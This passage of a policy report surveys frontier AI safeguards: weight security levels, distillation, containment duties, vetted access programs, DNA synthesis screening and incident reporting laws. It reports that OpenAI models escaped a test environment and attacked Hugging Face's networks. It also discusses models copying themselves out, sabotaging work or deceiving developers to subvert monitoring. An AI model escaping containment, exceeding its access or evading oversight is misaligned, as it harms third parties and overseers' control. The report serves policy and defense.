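The FRONTIER Act would reduce the problem for large developers by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The yearly audit would become much more useful, without changing the auditor's job, if frameworks had to include measurable commitments, but it would be no stricter than the one in Illinois if the requirements only repeated the bill's list of topics.

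A smaller change, which would not need new standards, is for legislators to require the auditor to list every commitment in the framework that is too vague to check, such as "appropriate content filtering." The company would have to publish the list, so developers that make precise commitments would get some credit for them. However, the content filter would not improve until someone with the power to demand a better one judged it inadequate.

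## Securing model weights and containing models during development

Content filters, account bans and monitoring run on the developer's own computers, so a thief who copies the weights to another machine gets the model without them. A model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to comply. Even if an auditor correctly judges these safeguards excellent, they cannot be relied on to prevent misuse once someone steals the weights.

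Running a stolen model costs very little compared with building one. The policy research organization RAND (2024) cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that using a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words. A developer also can't recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them. According to RAND, outsiders had already copied the weights of at least one leading model by 2024, and perhaps a second.

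Model weights become worth stealing before release, as soon as training has produced a capable model. At that point the developer may not have finished its safety training or built its filters. Developers also keep versions that don't refuse requests, for use in capability tests, and theft of these would be the most dangerous. A model under test could also do harm without being stolen, by reaching computers that its developer never meant it to access. So a law has to cover both securing the weights against unauthorized access and containing the model to keep it out of other people's systems.

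### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords to bribed employees and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these methods. The researchers proposed five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attacks a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should probably stop |
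|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals who put in moderate effort |
| SL3 | Operations by criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and industrial spies, and theft by insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

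SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. To reach SL3, a company has to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and require those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. It also has to hire an elite outside team to attack its defenses, including with the access an employee would have.

SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. These limits work because models are so large. A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If hardware capped the outgoing flow at 1 megabyte a second, copying it would take 23 days, giving the company a much better chance of noticing. Researchers could still use the model, because its written answers take up far less space than its weights.

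RAND says its lists of measures are advice, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what criminals can. If a law simply required "SL4", developers and regulators would probably argue for years about whether a given system met it. The scale is still useful to legislators because it lets them specify which attackers a company must be ready for.

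### Where developers stand

Developers generally don't publish a security level that an outsider has checked, so the evidence about their security is indirect. It suggests that in early 2026 none of them could reliably withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from an industry task force whose contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and describes some requirements as significant departures from current practice. The task force also notes that current AI chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and commercial chip designs generally don't assume that an attacker can get at the hardware.

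Anthropic gave one of the clearer public statements of a security target in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections. It aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers without state backing. This is close to SL3, but Anthropic's policy did not cover sophisticated insiders, and protecting against them is one of the hardest parts of that level. Stating a target also does not prove that a company has met it.

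*Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes model weights as sometimes still being stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a developer that allowed storage on laptops would fall below SL2 regardless of its other defenses. The speaker expected the practice to decline.

### What laws and proposals require

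SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders, and to do what they describe. A company could write that it "limits access to authorized staff" and still authorize 900 people.

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a similar item on protecting nonpublic weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. It could become much stricter in practice, because the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for every item in the framework. For example, Commerce could limit how many employees have access to the weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from how a developer stores a model, so a licensed assessor could find a very large developer's safeguards inadequate because its weights were easy to steal.

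Disclosure works worse for security than for most other safeguards, because a detailed public account of a company's defenses would help attackers. SB 53 sensibly lets companies redact such details, but what remains is too general for outsiders to judge. Any outside assessment therefore has to come from someone with legal access to the full account.

The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory can show this by setting a security goal that names the attackers it means to withstand, then meeting that goal through the Code's measures or others that achieve the same result. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing, which is roughly SL3. Whether it must also cover hostile states depends on which attackers the company can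 expect, given what its models can do. The Code exempts models less capable than one anyone can already download, since guarding them would achieve little.

Anthropic has made the most detailed American proposal for a duty to secure models. A developer would have to maintain a security program covering its model weights, training and inference computers, partners' access and internal development processes. The program would have to protect against both outsiders and insiders, in proportion to the damage a breach could do. The developer would describe the program publicly in general terms and give the agency detailed documents on request.

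The company would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, including tests for insider threats. The agency would learn what categories of problems the testers found and whether the company had fixed them. Anthropic's earlier proposal, from 2025, contained no security measures, unlike every other framework CSIS compared. CSIS called the omission surprising, given how important it is for developers to protect their weights.

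The new proposal's weak point is enforcement. It lists penalties for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports, but a poor security program is neither penalized nor grounds for restricting a model. An agency that learned of a serious flaw from a penetration test would apparently have no power to fine the company for not repairing it. Legislators could fix this by setting a deadline for repairs.

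| Law or proposal | Main security duty | Insider threats | Tests of defenses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe practices for unreleased weights and follow them | Description must cover them | Not required | Law |
| FRONTIER Act | Same, subject to minimum requirements set by Commerce | Not named | Not named | Bill, not law |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Adequate cybersecurity; under the Code, set and meet a security goal | Required under the Code | Required under the Code | Act is law; Code is voluntary |
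| Anthropic | Full security program, scaled to the damage a breach could do | Required | Required, with findings reported by category | Company proposal |

### Distillation and leaked know-how

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A company might send a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but it can pick up much of the original's skill in the subjects the questions covered. It doesn't come with the original developer's filters or monitoring.

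Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which is training another model on a model's outputs, because the developer sells access to those outputs. RAND lists distillation among its 38 methods of attack, and its SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how many queries one account can make. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets a developer has to protect.

The weight security items in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't cover distillation, because distilling a model doesn't modify or transfer its weights. Anthropic's framework says developers should monitor for unauthorized distillation, but the statutory provision it recommends only creates channels for developers to report known attacks, and their efforts to detect and prevent them, to the agency and each other. So none of the American measures in the table would clearly require monitoring for distillation.

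The channels would be worth having even without a duty to monitor, because a developer sees only its own customers and may miss a campaign spread across several companies. The case for a monitoring duty is less clear. Developers would have to watch their customers more closely, and a legitimate business that sends millions of queries can look much like a distiller. Developers also write the terms of service that decide which distillation is "unauthorized", and they usually forbid customers to build competing products. A broad duty could therefore use public power to protect companies from competition. It would be better to limit the duty to large-scale extraction of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking.

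Know-how is even harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to methods for improving models and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can pass on some of these methods in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. A rival that learned them would still need to pay for the computing and data to train a model, so it still makes sense to protect weights first.

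### The attempt to add containment duties

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in August 2026 that he was trying to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines" to the bill (Defense One, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). His comments followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. He hoped for a committee vote in September, but he was still asking for advice on how to write the guidelines and did not say what they would require.

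The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 and had recorded no further action on it by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December, so it imposed no containment duty.

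Subramanyam said that the bill already assumes a good deal of containment, through the outside bodies that would work with developers. That is partly right. Loss of control counts as a catastrophic risk under the bill, so an assessor of a very large developer could ask how the company isolates its models. But the framework's nine listed topics don't include containment. The closest one, unauthorized transfer of weights, would cover a model that copied itself to an outside computer, but not one that attacked another company's network while its weights stayed where they were. Commerce could fill the gap without Congress, because the minimum requirements can address more than the bill specifies.

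Europe's Code is already more explicit in treating models as possible insiders. It calls for signatories to protect against a model that copies itself to outside systems or sabotages work, partly by running models in isolated environments. Thiergart and colleagues also classify misaligned models as an insider threat. They expect defenses against states to help a great deal against such models, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for them.

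A fair argument against putting detailed containment rules in a statute is that they could prevent proper testing. If Congress required developers to keep every model under test off the internet, they could not properly test a model designed to browse the web, and would learn about its faults after customers started using it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for relying on licensed assessors instead of writing technical standards into law.

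Congress could require a result without specifying a technique. For example, it could bar developers from testing a model's hacking ability in an environment that can reach other people's systems without the owners' consent. Someone who did not design the test would have to confirm beforehand that the environment met this requirement, and the developer would have to monitor the test and be able to stop it. The rule would stay relevant as the technology changed, and complying would cost little because it mostly requires a company to check its own setup.

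### What state-level security would cost

Protecting weights from the most capable states takes much more work. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To resist it, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, in buildings that meet many of the standards for handling classified information. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility.

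That would slow research. Staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves by hand on encrypted drives, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, according to the draft itself. Engineers would also have to test and sign all code before running it near the weights.

Whether SL5 is worthwhile depends mostly on what a thief could do with the model. Suppose it costs a developer $2 billion a year, including the cost of delay, and cuts the yearly chance of a theft from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. If 1 theft in 100 led to a $1 trillion disaster, the extra security would prevent $450 million in expected harm a year, less than a quarter of its cost. If 1 in 10 did, it would prevent $4.5 billion, more than twice its cost. The benefit also shrinks if others will soon release an equally capable downloadable model, because security then delays a thief's access to those capabilities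 by only a few months.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a law should require the strongest security only for the most dangerous models. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose model could help a rival state build better models.

New buildings and redesigned chips take years, so a developer can't wait to order them until a test shows that its model is dangerous. The task force proposes that companies prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Even six months is long at the current pace of AI progress, because METR estimates that the length of task that models can complete more than triples in that time.

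A sensible legal duty would therefore require large developers to meet something like SL3 now, including its protections against insiders, and to show the regulator a credible plan for reaching SL5. Once a model crossed a set threshold, the developer would have to carry out the plan and limit its work with that model until it had done so. Applying the duty to every large developer would keep careful companies from losing ground to domestic rivals that skipped the expense. It would not protect them from foreign rivals, which is the best argument against imposing the full cost too early.

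Developers should probably pay for most of this. They already have a commercial reason to protect a model that was very expensive to train, and they can pass some of the expense on to customers. But they will spend too little if left alone, since other people would suffer most of the harm from a theft.

Developers cannot buy all the security they need. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough to catch a foreign agent, and suggest that government may have to help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. IFP, a think tank, has published a proposal by people who worked on RAND's scale for a national "sprint" toward SL5. Taxpayers may reasonably object to subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. Public money is easiest to justify for vetting, intelligence and research into secure chips, which would help every developer and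 are hard for any single company to provide.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with outside evaluators. Anthropic would require anyone with privileged access to a model, such as a version without its safeguards, to protect it in proportion to the damage that misuse could do. The rule is reasonable, but a nonprofit with 40 employees can't build a facility that resists a foreign intelligence service. Evaluators could instead work in the developer's secure buildings, if the law guaranteed them entry.

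## Restricting access to dangerous capabilities

Most people who want to misuse a frontier model don't need to steal it, because they can open an account with the developer. Someone planning a biological attack would probably also deal with other companies, such as a cloud provider and a synthetic DNA supplier. Each of these companies can refuse customers, and legislators can require them to check customers first.

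### Filters and false alarms

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Most also run a filter, usually a smaller AI model that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. Some monitor accounts over time, since a user can split a dangerous project into many innocent-looking questions.

Malicious users are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 100 of a service's 10 million users are malicious, and its filter flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would then flag 99 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the people it flags would be malicious.

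That is high enough for blocking a single answer, which does little harm to an innocent user, but far too low for closing accounts or calling the police. A second check with the same error rates would flag 98 of the 99 malicious users and only about 10 of the innocent ones, so about 91% of the people flagged twice would be malicious. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a human reviewer may well flag the same virologist's question that the filter did. Spending half an hour on each flagged user would also take about 5,000 hours.

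False alarms also fall unevenly across users. If 20,000 of the users are microbiologists and security researchers and the filter flags 40% of them, they account for 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. The filter is then close to unusable for the people who work on vaccines and software repairs, even though the average false alarm rate is only 0.1%. This is the main argument for vetted access, in which a developer gives dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

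### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

The largest trials of vetted access have been in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same skills to find flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organizations access through a program described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. The program's launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

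By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

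The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that early access helps defenders find problems. The number repaired would be a better measure of safety, and Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck.

The program has since become a more ordinary product, although US export controls on Mythos 5 interrupted it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can apply to use the current version. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Someone who found a universal jailbreak for Fable might therefore get much of what Mythos offers without an identity check.

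In June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of these hacking abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It has evidently decided since then that its safeguards are good enough to release the model with them. It may be right, but no American frontier AI law sets a standard for that decision.

### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual applicants must show government identification and pass "know your customer" checks like those at a bank, and OpenAI considers signals such as the health of their device (Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). They must also log in with a physical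 security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to take over an account.

The program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking tasks, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack:

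| Option | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the general model had learned to refuse them. The test shows that restricting these capabilities depends heavily on approving the right people for Red. Blue may still be useful for more routine work such as code review, for which OpenAI recommends it.

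Approvals can go wrong. OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to reapply. OpenAI requires separate approval for its newer GPT-6 Cyber model and accepts connections to it only from approved network addresses. These extra checks seem sensible because the model refuses so few requests.

OpenAI has also staged the release of a general model, Astra. In August it delayed the release after Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September it said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

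### Costs to researchers, privacy and smaller firms

OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Axios reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Vetting helps those who pass, but Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A freelance researcher could lose work to a competitor without learning why OpenAI turned her down.

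Early access also brings a commercial advantage. If a large software company gets a powerful model six months before a small rival does, it can fix its products first and advertise that they are safer. Anthropic's preference for organizations whose failure would hurt the most people is easy to defend on safety grounds, but it favors large ones.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the use of Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A security firm's requests may describe unrepaired flaws in its clients' systems, which makes the stored data valuable to a thief. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and it lets some existing customers avoid retention until that system is ready. Smaller developers would have to build a vetting operation with far fewer customers to pay for it.

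If legislators make vetting compulsory, they should require developers to publish their criteria, decide on applications by a deadline and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. An impostor could learn how to pass from detailed reasons for a refusal, but an independent reviewer could see those reasons in confidence.

A user banned by one developer can also move to another. Anthropic proposes legal protection for developers that share threat intelligence, jailbreaks and vetting practices with each other and the government. That would help, provided companies don't circulate the names of everyone a filter flags. In the example above, such a list would shut about 10,000 innocent people out of every major service to stop 99 malicious ones.

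### The cryptography findings

Developers sometimes restrict access to what a model has discovered as well as to the model itself. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

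Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had called for an immediate move to "post-quantum" cryptography, which does not share the weaknesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and that organizations should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common methods, could be at risk (Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

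Secrecy makes sense here because organizations need months or years to replace their encryption, while an attacker could use a published method at once. But a bank that isn't among the briefed companies has to spend heavily based on a warning it can't check. The secrecy also may not last long. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could do the same, and the joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

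No American frontier AI law appears to have required the companies to report the discovery. A narrow duty to tell a designated agency when a model finds a serious flaw in widely used infrastructure would place almost no burden on responsible developers. Legislators should choose the agency carefully, because an intelligence service might prefer to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

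A group that wants to avoid a developer's checks could train its own model, but it would probably have to rent the computers. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity and business purpose of any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and keep the ability to shut down the customer's machines. The requirement would have applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 12 days. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no similar requirement.

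In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and the proposal never took effect.

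Such checks would help identify who is training very large models and let someone stop a dangerous run. Few customers are that large, so the checks would inconvenience few innocent people. They would do much less about a small group that uses an existing model. A single powerful server can run many downloadable models, and thousands of ordinary businesses rent servers like that. A threshold low enough to include those servers would bring back the false-alarm problem, and cloud providers generally don't look at what their customers compute. Customers could also rent from a provider in another country.

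### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their model weights, which is called open-weight release. As with stolen weights, the developer can't recall the copies on other people's machines, and users can remove the filters and train the model not to refuse requests. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it runs itself can add a filter the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can do little more than issue a warning.

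In late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months in late 2025, while the UK AI Security Institute cited a gap of four to eight months. These figures come mostly from general benchmarks, so the gap in a particular skill such as virology could be larger or smaller. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. Restricting access to a closed model therefore gives defenders some months, and its value depends on how they use that time.

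People who would restrict open release emphasize that it can't be undone. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, and that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers special access. Defenders of open release answer that researchers shouldn't need a company's permission to study its model. They also argue that open models let small firms and poorer countries build on AI cheaply, and that openness keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended in 2024 that the government monitor open models but not yet restrict them, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages their release.

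Defenders of openness also ask how much danger a new open model adds beyond what is already available. Developers should measure this "marginal risk", but not only against the previous release. If ten releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply that chance by about 2.6.

American restrictions would also do nothing about models published in China, and might only push users toward them. This is a strong objection to restricting models that match what is already available, but a much weaker one to restricting a model that would be the most dangerous anyone could download.

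Instead of banning the publication of open models, a law could require developers to test them realistically first. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere found in 2025 that models trained this way resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing biology, but could still use the information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering the data is therefore worth doing for open models, but not enough by itself.

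No American or EU law bans publishing the weights of a frontier model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover both open and closed models. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker with an unrestricted model still needs materials. Laboratories often order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer learned what to order from a closed model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

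The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, and President Biden's 2023 order made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump revoked that requirement in 2025, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts.

A new U.S. policy on DNA screening followed on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will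 test the screening systems. New benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The policy's biggest weakness is that it exempts privately funded buyers, since a would-be bioterrorist is unlikely to depend on a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded buyers may screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes experts who raise other problems. Kevin Esvelt of MIT says that a malicious buyer could split an order into short pieces from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford isn't sure that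 NIST will get the money for its new work.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, neither of which is law, would extend gene synthesis screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate bill, from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The House bill was introduced on August 31 and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Companies rarely ask to be regulated, but DNA makers that already screen have a commercial reason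 to want their competitors to do it too.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that an American law could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep access to the US market. It also notes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

Near-universal screening matters because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% screened and nine-tenths of those recognized a dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still have a 28% chance of getting it through. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would almost always succeed, so Sentinel Bio also wants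 policies that keep that information uncertain. It wants legitimate customers, who place almost all orders, to face little cost or delay.

Screening software also has to be updated as AI improves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening systems missed many of them. After the systems' makers updated their software, it still missed about 3% of the rewritten sequences most likely to work. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

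| Step | Who takes it | What the law requires in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and account monitoring | Developer | SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their frameworks; the EU AI Act requires mitigation of systemic risks, and its voluntary Code lists filters as an option |
| Vetted access and staged release | Developer | Same; no law requires either step by name |
| Customer checks for large training runs | Cloud provider | No US requirement; SB 1047 vetoed, Commerce proposal not in effect |
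| Withholding model weights | Developer | No requirement |
| DNA synthesis screening | DNA supplier | US federal funding condition, in full force from October 2027; bills would cover more buyers |

### Faster patching and early access for defenders

Anthropic devotes the second half of its federal framework to protections that work whichever model an attacker uses. For cybersecurity, the framework would fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does today, and to process each one in under seven days. An agency that could process 100 reports a week would need nearly two years to handle the 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found in about two months. With ten times the capacity, it would need ten weeks.

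Releasing a patch can put anyone who hasn't installed it at greater risk, because attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI makes this faster. If a hospital takes 60 days to install a patch, attackers have most of that time to exploit the flaw. Anthropic would therefore set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure, adjusted to each sector, since a power plant can't restart its control systems whenever a patch arrives. It would also send engineers to water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts that can't afford their own, and replace equipment too old to receive updates.

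These measures would take years to carry out fully, and defenders may have much less time. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories sell AI or security products, so they benefit from the alarm, but the results from Glasswing are consistent with the warning.

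Early access helps only the defenders who get it soon enough. If attackers obtain a similar open model eight months after the first vetted release, a water utility that needs three months to find and repair its flaws must get access within five months of that release. This is a reason to widen vetted access quickly, but each new organization might misuse the model or let someone steal it. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year for each organization, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5% across 50 organizations, 18% across 200, and nearly 100% across 10,000.

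Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools. At that scale, vetting alone can't keep a capability away from attackers, so developers would also have to rely on monitoring and on closing abused accounts quickly. The framework calls for the government to help develop safeguards for such a wide release, but it includes no requirement that developers vet anyone.

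Anthropic recommends preparing for biological attacks with surveillance that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth funding even if AI never contributes to an attack. But taxpayers would pay for most of them, while AI companies earn revenue from models that add to the danger. Legislators could reasonably ask the largest developers to help pay.

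Defenders can catch up much faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Once someone has written and tested a software patch, millions of computers can install it within days. A vaccine against a new virus takes months to develop and produce, and the virus spreads in the meantime. Developers should therefore restrict dangerous biological abilities more tightly and for longer than hacking abilities.

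## Reporting, investigating and responding to incidents

Even good safeguards sometimes fail, and someone then has to notice the failure, judge how serious it is, stop it, report it, find the cause and correct it. American frontier AI laws mostly cover reporting. SB 53 leaves the quality of the response to each company's safety framework.

### What developers must report, and how soon

In SB 53, the California Legislature defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

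- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

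California apparently does not require a developer to tell the state that a foreign government has stolen the weights of even its most dangerous model, if the weights have not yet been used to hurt anyone. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would drop the injury condition for both unauthorized access to weights and loss of control. Anthropic's federal proposal would keep that condition for loss of control.

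The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

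The broadest American definition of an incident is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on June 25. It would require developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as significant risks to report a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorized access to systems, credible attempts to steal weights, and new abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

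| Law or proposal | Does loss of control count without an injury? | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Law |
| RAISE Act | No | 72 hours | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Bill, not law |
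| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for designated models | 7 days; sooner for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | Bill, not law |
| EU Code of Practice | Depends on the harm; a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 2 to 15 days | Voluntary |
| Anthropic | No | 15 days | Company proposal |

The starting point of a reporting deadline can matter as much as its length. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes New York's 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A company that hasn't finished its analysis could say it hasn't yet made that determination. The FRONTIER Act's reporting period would start once the developer learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which is harder to put off.

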